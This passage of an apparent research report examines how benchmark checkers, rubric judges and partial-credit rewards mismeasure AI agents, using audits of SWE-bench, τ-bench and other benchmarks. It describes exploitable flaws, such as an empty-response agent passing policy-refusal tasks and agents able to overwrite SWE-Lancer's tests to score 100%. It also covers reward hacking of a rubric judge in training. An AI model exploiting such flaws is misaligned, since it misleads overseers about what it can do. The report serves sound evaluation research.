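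On SpatialBench-Long, counting the top tenth of rubric scores as high and the rest as low gives these four groups:

| | Passes the checker | Fails the checker |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | 27 attempts. Probably successes, unless the rubric and the answer key share a mistake | 52 attempts. The judge or rubric missed an error, or the checker rejected a valid answer |
| **Low score** | 20 attempts. The agent guessed well or the checker was too lenient, or the rubric penalised a valid method | 693 attempts. Probably failures, unless both rejected a valid approach |

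Sometimes the two disagree and neither is wrong, as when an agent does a mostly sound analysis but gets the last decision wrong.

Diks and colleagues say experts would need to read the attempts to distinguish valid alternative analyses from ordinary errors and from work the judges scored too generously.

### Correct work that fails

Checkers for mathematics often reject a right answer because of how the model wrote it. Tao and colleagues compared checkers with a reward model on 750 answers from three models to 250 problems, including olympiad questions with complicated answer formats. The table gives the full results.

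| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, most conservative | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Rule-based checker, Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based checker, best version | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, cut-off 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, cut-off 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, cut-off 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
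| Reward model, cut-off 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they often rejected right ones. The Math-Verify library, for example, rejected some answers that listed the same items as the reference answer in a different order. The study's accuracy figures imply that about 51.5% of the 750 answers were right. On that basis, about 49% of the answers that the most conservative checker rejected were right, as were about 25% of those that the best checker rejected.

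The reward model correctly accepted many of these answers, but it was not better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones. At the strictest cut-off, it accepted fewer right answers than the best checker and still accepted 18.1% of the wrong ones. Its loosest cut-off would be even less useful on tasks that models rarely solve. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were right, it would accept about 46 of them along with 441 wrong ones. Tao and colleagues concluded that training should use both the reward model and a checker, and built a method called HERO to do so.

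Software tests can reject correct work too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the problem description:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced a detail of the original repair that a valid solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails at once.
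- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to have faulty tests, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set of 500, since the audit did not cover the other 362. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

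Some models passed these faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning contained details from the software's release notes, including a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not clearly ask for. Such a patch may be correct, but the pass partly reflects memorization. A judge working from the description would have no reason to give credit for the parameter.

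### Wrong work that passes

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two requirements for a trustworthy pass. Outcome validity means a pass shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means only an agent with the relevant ability can complete it. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these requirements into specific checks, such as whether the agent can reach the answer key and whether it could pass by guessing. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had problems with outcome validity and seven with task validity.

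In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer by reading and changing a database. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The checker passes an agent on these tasks if the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses passes all of them. That agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 14 models on the same 50 airline tasks, at least seven scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30%.

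A rubric could catch this if its criteria required the agent to look up the booking and explain the refusal. The empty response would then get a low score even though it passed, and the low score would be the better measure of the agent's performance.

The faults in other benchmarks varied:

- SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming tasks, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100%.
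- KernelBench, which tests low-level code for graphics chips, varied the numbers it fed to the code but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- WebArena, a test of web browsing, accepted answers that buried the right information among irrelevant material. Together with an unreliable judge, this raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.
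- OSWorld, a test of computer use, had the opposite problem. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

Programs that check office documents can miss even a decisive error. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe 603 checkers that Scale AI, a company that sells training data, generated with coding models. All 603 gave full marks to a correct reference answer. The team then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. In 25 cases the checker still gave full marks. In the other 13 the score fell by only between 0.4% and 10.7%, because the wrong number was one item in a weighted average.

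### Have the faults been fixed?

Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to find and fix faults in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The benchmark had counted one kind of database attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the log, even if the command never ran, which inflated results by 32.5%. Agents could also reach a server that should have been accessible only through a successful attack, and closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

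τ-bench also failed correct work, and the repairs to it mostly address that problem. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys included flight cancellations that the policy did not allow. *SABER* (2025) identifies retail tasks in which a customer asked to "pay with the credit card" but had several cards on file, and provides a corrected version of the benchmark.

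*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) measured how often models passed a task on all five attempts. The corrections raised the average from 20.8% on the original airline tasks to 40.0% on a corrected subset.

In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, incorporated many outside corrections to its airline, retail and telecom tasks. Its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, mentions wrong expected actions, ambiguities and tighter grading, but not the agent that does nothing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which used the airline and retail tasks from a later version of the benchmark, reports that many of these tasks still call for a refusal, and that grading by outcome and grading by behaviour give different results on them. The answer keys have improved, but an unchanged database is still weak evidence that an agent understood the policy.

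SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, also had faults. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated overall that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

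Some of these tests were too strict and others too lenient. The engineers judged lenient tests, which let an incomplete repair pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit that used Claude to analyse 100 random tasks. One task asked for registration without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another task's tests wrongly required the operator "is not one of" to return false for the number 3 and a list that did not contain 3.

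### Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

Tests check whether code works in particular cases. The people who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code unchanged. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches that AI had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each one.

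The maintainers' decisions were inconsistent, so METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Even after METR divided the AI results by that figure, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On this adjusted scale, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

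A patch's rejection did not always mean that the tests were wrong to pass it. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, and a badly written patch can still fix the problem. Other rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and in those cases the tests were too lenient. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which a human developer would have had.

METR also asked maintainers to rate how close each patch was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. Counting anything above 80% as a success gave similar results, so small remaining objections alone did not explain the gap.

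The maintainers found little evidence of the opposite error. They looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, though they seem to conflict. With only 27 problems, the true share of problems with this error could be as high as about 19%, and OpenAI had chosen problems on which models often failed. A faulty test also accepts valid patches that happen to use the name or behaviour it requires.

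These results make the AUC of 0.886 for rubric scores on software patches harder to interpret. Raghavendra and colleagues' rubrics give credit for small, well-placed edits, which maintainers may value but tests mostly don't measure. If a patch loses points for needless changes but passes the tests, it counts against the rubric when the AUC is calculated, even if a maintainer would have rejected the patch for those changes. METR did not score its patches with rubrics, so we can't tell from its results how often this happens.

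### Low-scoring patches that pass the tests

Raghavendra and colleagues checked whether such low scores were justified. They used 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified and counted a rubric score of 0.7 or more as acceptance. They then gave GPT-5 the problem description, the hidden tests and the human-written repair, and had it label the rubric's judgments as useful or faulty.

When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, 54% of the failed criteria reflected substantive concerns, most often that the patch treated a symptom instead of the underlying cause or overlooked unusual inputs. The other 46% reflected flaws in the rubric, such as criteria that required one particular solution, repeated another criterion or conflicted with the problem description.

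The 54% is a share of criteria, not of patches, so a patch that fails six criteria, five of them unreasonable, may still have a real defect. But a substantive concern doesn't prove that the patch is wrong, because the label means only that the concern was sensible, and nobody ran new tests to confirm it.

GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics as the judge, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes when it labelled them. Having the human patch as a reference could also make a criterion look reasonable because that patch met it, even if another solution would have worked without meeting it.

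Human-written patches give some evidence that doesn't depend on those labels. All of them pass the tests, and they averaged above 0.8 on rubrics written by leading models. They lost points mainly on criteria about where and how much to edit, which were sometimes stricter than the accepted repair. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against a patch when it comes mostly from those criteria than when it comes from a missed requirement.

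The rubric's criteria could also be unsound when the rubric and the tests agreed. When both accepted a patch or both rejected it, GPT-5 labelled 22% of the rubric's judgments as faulty.

Some scores are wrong because of what the judge receives rather than the rubric. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared its input had left out the charts. With the charts included, the score rose to 0.98. The judge could also detect a bar that pointed the wrong way in another memo, whose score fell to 0.35. On another task, the judge gave three copies of the same work 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a checker gave all three the same score.

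### How checker errors lower the AUC

Suppose a score is perfect, giving 1 to every good attempt and 0 to every bad one. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 are good. The checker doesn't use the score, and it wrongly fails 20% of the good attempts and wrongly passes 2% of the bad ones.

It then passes 40 good attempts and 19 bad ones, for a pass rate of 5.9%, the same as on SpatialBench-Long. It fails 10 good attempts and 931 bad ones. Good attempts make up 67.8% of the passes and 1.1% of the fails. For a score with only two values, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between these shares:

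AUC = 0.5 + (0.678 − 0.011) ÷ 2 = 0.83

The score has made no mistakes, but it appears to rank about one pair in six wrongly. Most of the damage comes from the false passes:

| Checker's mistakes | Good and bad among passes | Good and bad among fails | AUC of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 0 | 0 and 950 | 1.00 |
| Fails 20% of good attempts | 40 and 0 | 10 and 950 | 0.99 |
| Passes 2% of bad attempts | 50 and 19 | 0 and 931 | 0.86 |
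| Both | 40 and 19 | 10 and 931 | 0.83 |

When success is rare, wrongly failed attempts are a tiny share of all the fails and barely affect the AUC, but a few wrongly passed attempts can be a large share of the passes and lower it a lot. Wrongly failed attempts matter much more when success is common. On Tao and colleagues' mathematics answers, about half of which were right, a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have an AUC of only 0.74 against the most conservative checker and 0.87 against the best one.

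The same reasoning works for an imperfect score. If the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the score, they shrink the AUC's distance from 0.5 by a fixed factor, here 0.678 − 0.011 = 0.667. A measured AUC of 0.79 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.93:

0.5 + (0.79 − 0.5) ÷ 0.667 ≈ 0.93

The error rates are invented, so this is not an estimate for SpatialBench-Long. That benchmark's checker requires an exact match on a structured answer, which may make false passes rarer than 2%.

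Mistakes that the rubric and the checker share instead raise the measured AUC above its true value. The SpatialBench-Long task authors wrote both the answer keys and the rubrics, so if a key is wrong, the rubric may reward the same wrong conclusion.

### Checking the disagreements

Experts could read all 72 SpatialBench-Long attempts whose high or low score disagreed with the outcome. If they found that just five of the 52 high-scoring fails were valid, the success rate in the top tenth of scores would rise from 34% to 41%.

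But reading only the disagreements would make the rubric look better than it is. Every correction to an outcome would turn a disagreement into an agreement, and reviewers would miss cases where the score and the checker were both wrong. If 2% of the 693 low-scoring fails were valid, the checker would have missed about 14 successes, in addition to the 47 it found. Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of the agreements, and they should judge each attempt without seeing its score or outcome.

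Developers can find some faults in a checker before any model attempts the task. The checker should pass a correct solution and a second one that uses a different method, and it should fail an agent that does nothing and a correct solution with one crucial value changed. Shi and colleagues' 603 checkers had all accepted a correct solution, but none of the 38 they tested with a corrupted solution rejected it.

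## Does rewarding partial credit in training produce more full successes?

Developers also train models on partial-credit scores and pass/fail outcomes, so a model can learn the wrong thing from a flawed score. Partial credit gives a model something to learn from when every attempt at a task fails. In a controlled comparison on programming problems, partial credit sped up early learning in one setting but didn't reliably produce more full successes. A command-line agent trained on partial credit improved a lot, but its developers also changed several other things.

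### How GRPO uses rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, gets a reward for each attempt, and changes so that attempts like the better-rewarded ones become more likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does this by comparing a group of attempts at the same task, often eight or sixteen. It gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group spread

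The spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose one of eight attempts passes, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the pass has an advantage of 2.65 and each fail has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

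All-fail groups are common on hard tasks. At SpatialBench-Long's pass rate of 5.9%, the chance that eight independent attempts all fail is:

(1 − 0.059)⁸ ≈ 0.61

A developer would need groups of 38 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one pass.

The 61% figure is calculated as if every task were equally hard, and uneven difficulty raises it. If half the tasks never passed and the other half passed 11.8% of the time, about 68% of groups would contain only fails. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a much larger effect in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. About 26% of the answers passed, so if the problems had been equally hard, the eight answers would have all passed or all failed in only about 9% of groups. This happened in about 65% of them.

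Partial credit leaves far fewer groups of attempts without a training signal, because failed attempts rarely all get the same score. Whether the model then learns to succeed depends on which failed attempts score higher.

### Only differences within a task count

GRPO subtracts the group average from each score, so raising or lowering every score in the group equally has no effect. If a rubric gives all eight attempts 0.3 for opening the data file, the advantages are the same as without those points. A score that mostly reflects task difficulty can therefore have a high pooled AUC and still be useless for training.

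Dividing by the spread creates another problem, because it makes small differences count as much as large ones. If four attempts score 0.52 and four score 0.50, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had passed and four had failed. The judge's inconsistency will cause some of those small differences. On SpatialBench-Long, different judges' scores for one model's attempts at the same task have a correlation of about 0.7, which implies that roughly 30% of the variation in a single judge's scores would be noise.

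### A higher average with fewer successes

Training on partial credit aims for the highest average score, which may not come with the highest success rate. Suppose one model always earns 0.9 and never passes, while another passes 60% of the time and otherwise earns 0.2:

| | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always earns 0.9 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Passes 60% of the time, otherwise earns 0.2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 60% |

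Partial-credit training would give a higher reward to the model that never passes. The same conflict can arise within one model that has two ways of doing a task, a cautious one that always earns 0.9 and a risky one that sometimes passes. In a group with four attempts of each kind, the average score would be about 0.79, so the cautious attempts would score above the group average and the risky ones, on average, below it. The risky method would have to pass more than 87.5% of the time to average more than 0.9.

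A model can also get stuck on partial success even when full success is possible and earns more. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved this for a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of answers. The training pressure towards an answer is proportional to its advantage multiplied by how often the model already gives it. (This analysis doesn't divide by the spread.)

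For example, suppose a model gives a fully correct answer 1% of the time, a partly correct one worth 0.8 points 20% of the time, and worthless answers otherwise. Its average reward is 0.17, so the pressure towards each of the two useful answers is:

- partly correct: 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.17) = 0.126
- fully correct: 0.01 × (1 − 0.17) = 0.008

Training pushes the model towards the partly correct answer about fifteen times as strongly as towards the correct one. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the rapid rise of the partly correct answer can make the correct answer rarer at first. Once the model gives the partly correct answer almost every time, it has few correct answers to learn from, and Shang and colleagues proved that it can remain in this state for an arbitrarily long time. If the partly correct answer received no reward, the model would move directly towards the correct one.

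They tested the idea by using GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on requests with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, the model tended to learn both with either reward.

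The rule did not hold in some tests where one instruction was much easier than the other. In those tests, the model quickly learned to follow both instructions with partial credit but failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward, which works only if the model sometimes follows both by chance.

SpatialBench-Long has some of the features that made partial credit fail. Many agents completed most of the analysis and then chose the wrong final answer. Rubric credit for the earlier decisions would reward work those agents can often do already. If every attempt in a group earned that credit and ended in the same wrong answer, the attempts would receive equal rewards, and GRPO would get no training signal from them.

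### When extra reward is harmless

Under one condition, developers can add rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works when the added reward for each step is the change in a "potential", a number attached to each situation the agent can be in. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the rule is:

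added reward = potential after the step − potential before it

Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 once an agent has loaded the data and 0.6 once it has chosen the right comparison. The agent gains 0.3 for each step. When the attempt ends, the potential returns to 0 and the agent loses 0.6, so the added rewards cancel out. An agent that undoes its progress also loses what it gained. Without that loss, an agent could collect points forever by undoing and repeating a step, as a simulated cyclist did when it learned to ride in circles instead of towards its goal.

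Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, except a rescaling of the original, can make a worse strategy earn the most reward on some tasks. Ordinary partial credit doesn't meet the condition, because a failed attempt that scores 0.9 keeps that score.

Potential-based rewards can help methods that assign credit to individual steps, because the model learns sooner which steps were useful. But they can't provide a training signal in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails and each attempt gets a single advantage. All the attempts start in the same situation, and the added rewards sum to the same total for each one, so subtracting the group average removes them.

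*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives credit for each intermediate point that an attempt shares with a known solution. An attempt that reaches the goal gets credit for every point, even if it took a different route, so the best possible behaviour is the same as under the strict reward. Under SpatialBench-Long's rubrics, by contrast, attempts that passed averaged only 72.2%.

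This guarantee applies only to a model that can succeed every time. A model that can't may get more reward by reliably getting close than by sometimes succeeding, as in the example (0.9 against 0.68).

### A controlled test on programming problems

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward, keeping all other training settings the same. One group of training runs used the share of tests passed as the reward, and the other used 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

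The researchers trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. Each of the 768 training steps used 64 problems, with 16 solutions per problem. They trained all three models with GRPO. They also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with RLOO, a related method that compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide the difference by the spread of the rewards.

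The table shows how often a single solution passed every test, and how often at least one of sixteen did:

| Model and method | One solution, strict reward | One solution, partial credit | Any of 16, strict reward | Any of 16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
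| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With one solution per problem, partial credit made almost no difference to the success rate in three of the four comparisons and lowered it by 2.2 points for Qwen3-4B. With sixteen solutions, partial credit did slightly worse in all four. These gaps are weak evidence of harm because each amounts to only seven to nine problems, and all four comparisons use the same test problems. However, they do make a large hidden benefit unlikely.

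Partial credit sped up early learning when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained with GRPO, but training that rewarded only full passes later caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the spread of rewards magnified the differences between partly correct solutions while full passes were scarce.

That model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. After GRPO training, the two versions had the same result on 97% of the training problems, with both solving 2,650 and both failing 774. Each version solved about half of the other 97, so partial credit did not lead the model to solve a new set of harder problems.

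### Why the extra signal didn't help

Li and colleagues first checked whether the share of tests passed was a dense signal. If most solutions had passed all the tests or none, the two rewards would have been almost the same. But among groups whose solutions received different rewards, 77.5% had at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the solutions in those groups scored between 0 and 1.

They then tested whether training on the signal made correct solutions more likely. They took an early version of the model and 392 problems on which all sixteen of its solutions had failed, but for which the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 had found a correct one. After one small training update on the failed solutions, the probability of the correct solution hardly changed. When they added a rewritten copy of the correct solution to the failed ones, the correct solution's probability rose noticeably under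 either reward.

An analysis of individual failed solutions traced this result to effects that largely cancelled out in many groups. Learning from some solutions made the correct one more likely, and learning from others made it less likely.

DeepSeek-R1 also compared each failed solution with the correct one and sorted the failures into two kinds. Fixable solutions needed only small repairs. Wrong-headed solutions used a different basic method, were too slow, or were fitted to the particular tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. On 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring wrong-headed solution passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable one.

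In one problem, the task is to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. One solution used the wrong method, multiplying all the numbers together and then dividing by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it too slow. Another solution was closer to the right method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training on the share of tests passed made the first method more likely and the second, more useful one less likely. On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one solution with the wrong method had a positive advantage while at least one fixable solution had a negative one.

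These figures may overstate the problem. DeepSeek-R1 compared each failure with a single correct solution, so it could have labeled a solution wrong-headed when that solution used another valid method and had one small bug. On the other 63.5% of the 318 problems, the best fixable solution scored at least as high as the best wrong-headed one. The share of tests passed carried some information about how close a solution was to being correct, but not enough to guide training reliably.

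Another reason is that easy tests often outnumber hard ones. Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones. A solution that passes only the easy tests scores 0.90. One that passes both hard tests but misses three easy ones scores 0.85, although it may have solved the main difficulty. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in a large set of programming problems. On 53% of the problems, the model Qwen3-8B passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times in five before training.

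Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards, letting it revise each program up to three times after seeing the test results. On problems from the competition site Codeforces, the model's success rate was 31.6% with the strict reward and 29.4% when the reward was the unweighted share of tests passed. It rose to 37.6% with a reward that gave more weight to hard tests and less to tests that were similar in difficulty to many others. The model also did better with this reward than with the strict one on the other four benchmarks in the comparison. Partial credit can therefore produce more full successes if the tests are weighted well.

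Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight and found no benefit (40.4%, versus 40.6% for the strict reward). But they sorted tests into three fixed levels of difficulty, while Wang and colleagues updated the weights as the model improved and corrected for the number of similar tests. The chance to revise may also have made partial credit more useful.

Rewarding presentation can help even less than rewarding easy tests. *Physics-R1* (2026) compared a strict reward for physics answers with a five-part reward that also gave credit for features such as mathematical formatting. It recommends the strict reward because a model could earn the formatting points without solving the problem.

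### An agent that improved with partial credit

The best case for partial credit comes from a much larger agent doing longer tasks. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to do command-line jobs such as finding a fault in a program's history, repairing it and proving that the repair works. The reward on every task was the number of automatic checks passed divided by 20, so passing ten of twenty checks earned 0.5, while passing two of four earned only 0.1.

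The agent fully solved 57 of the 89 tasks (64.0%) in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate task set, up from 44 (49.4%). The 64.0% was the best result among several versions saved during training, so chance probably raised it a little, but the weakest version evaluated during training still solved about 55%. The trained agent also solved 38.0% of another set of 100 hard tasks, up from 28.3%.

The average partial-credit reward in training rose quickly for about 50 steps and then stayed almost flat. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was still 55% to 57% at step 60 and peaked at step 110. The average reward was therefore a poor guide to when the agent would start completing more tasks.

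An earlier run with a strict reward reached only 47.2%, but it differed from the later run in several other ways:

| | Strict reward | Count of passed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 14,601 tasks from a public collection | 15,000 newly generated tasks, selected for quality |
| Success rate before training | 43.8% | 49.4% |
| Critic at the start | Untrained for this work | Already trained on attempts at similar tasks |
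| Routing replay, a method for stabilising training | No | Yes |
| Best success rate | 47.2% | 64.0% |

The strict run improved by 3.4 points, but it started from a weaker model. T1's training method, PPO, uses a separate network called the critic to estimate how much reward an attempt will earn, whereas GRPO uses the group average. In the strict run, the critic's early predictions were far worse than guessing the average reward every time, so they added noise to the training. In the later run, once the critic's predictions had settled, they accounted for 71% to 86% of the variation in rewards.

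Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect of the reward. Isolating it would take a second run with a strict reward and the same tasks, starting model, critic preparation and stabilising method. The gain didn't depend entirely on selecting the best tasks, since the agent reached 59.9% in another run that used the same starting model and kind of reward on a larger, unselected set of tasks.

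A GRPO run on the same 15,000 tasks used the count of passed checks as its reward. Its success rate was 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the PPO run had reached 56.2% after 10. The difference is only four tasks, and 20 steps is a short test, but these results give no sign that counting checks was enough by itself.

### More usable groups, but no better search

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) separated the amount of training signal from its content. They trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find passages containing the answer. The model wrote eight versions of each question, and each group of eight could be used for training if their rewards differed.

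One study of rewriting questions for search compared a strict reward for finding the answer near the top of the results with a denser reward based on how high the answers appeared and how many passages contained one. A third version added a rubric developed from experts' comments on about 100 rewrites. Its criteria were whether the rewrite kept the question's meaning, included the important names, and was specific and clearly written.

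| | Usable groups | Answer in the top 3 results | Answer in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Strict reward | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Denser search reward | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Denser search reward with rubric | 44% to 45% | 73.6% to 74.0% | 83.9% |

The denser search reward made 6.4 times as many groups usable and produced better results than the strict reward, but it did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric raised the share of usable groups by only about three percentage points, yet search then did better than the unchanged question. The content of the rubric therefore mattered more than the number of extra groups it made usable.

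Unlike on SpatialBench-Long, the strict reward was uninformative here mainly because most groups contained only successes. Bansal and colleagues report that all eight rewrites failed in only about 18% of groups. Another 6.5% of groups were usable, so all eight rewrites must have succeeded in roughly three quarters. The denser reward therefore mainly separated good rewrites from slightly better ones, and the experiment provides little evidence about learning to solve tasks that a model almost always fails.

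### What might reconcile the results

One likely explanation is that points represent different amounts of progress. In one of Li and colleagues' two problem sets, a typical problem has about 100 tests, many of which may check the same behaviour on different inputs. A typical T1 task has four checks, which its developers designed to represent roughly equal amounts of work. Passing three of these four checks probably shows more progress than passing 75 of 100 similar tests. Wang and colleagues improved results by reweighting tests, which supports this explanation.

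The critic may matter too. GRPO needs several attempts at each task to calculate an average, but T1 used the critic's estimate instead and made only one attempt at each task, so it could practise on many more tasks in each step. The critic also estimated the likely reward throughout an attempt, which helped identify the useful commands, whereas GRPO normally gives every command in an attempt the same advantage. Li and colleagues studied only methods without a critic and limit their conclusion to those methods.

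Dividing by 20 instead of by the task's own number of checks probably matters only with PPO, where the fixed scale gives more influence to tasks with many checks. Under GRPO, it would multiply all the rewards in a group by the same factor, and dividing by the spread of those rewards would cancel that factor.

The results also depend on how often the model already succeeds. Li and colleagues trained mostly on problems the models could already solve some of the time, so the models had plenty of successes to learn from under the strict reward. T1 also improved most on tasks of medium difficulty, where its success rate rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest tasks, it rose only from 30% to 33%.

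If a model never succeeds, it learns nothing from a strict reward, and partial credit may not help either. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models trained with a strict reward learned to produce a particular quotation only if they already produced it sometimes. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried several methods, including denser rewards, on a route-finding task that their model had never solved. None of these methods worked, but adding easier versions of the task did, without any change to the training method.

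*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure on real software repairs. A model with 14 billion parameters received an average reward of about 0.18 even though only 5% of its attempts passed any test. No attempt scored above about 0.37, so attempts that passed a test contributed at most about 0.02 to that average, and most of the reward must have come from attempts that passed none. After 146 training steps, the average reward had not risen and the model had not learned to fix any new faults. The training set had only about 280 problems, which may also have been too few.

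Partial credit did help in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used programming tasks that the model had never solved in many attempts. Training on the strict reward from the start failed. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model soon stopped improving, with fewer than 1% of its programs passing every test. But those few programs could earn the strict reward, and when the researchers switched to it, the model learned to solve the tasks. Li and colleagues tried a similar switch on their more ordinary problems and reached a success rate of 40.6%, the same as with the strict reward alone.

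## Why can a score stop predicting success once a model is trained on it?

A correlation between scores and success describes only the attempts on which it was measured. Training makes a model produce more of whatever earns points, so the correlation may not hold for its later attempts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions using a weak judge. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria near the start of training and 65% by the end.

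The score and the quality of the answers usually rise together at first. Later the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines this problem. The base policy is how a system behaves before training. A proxy reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

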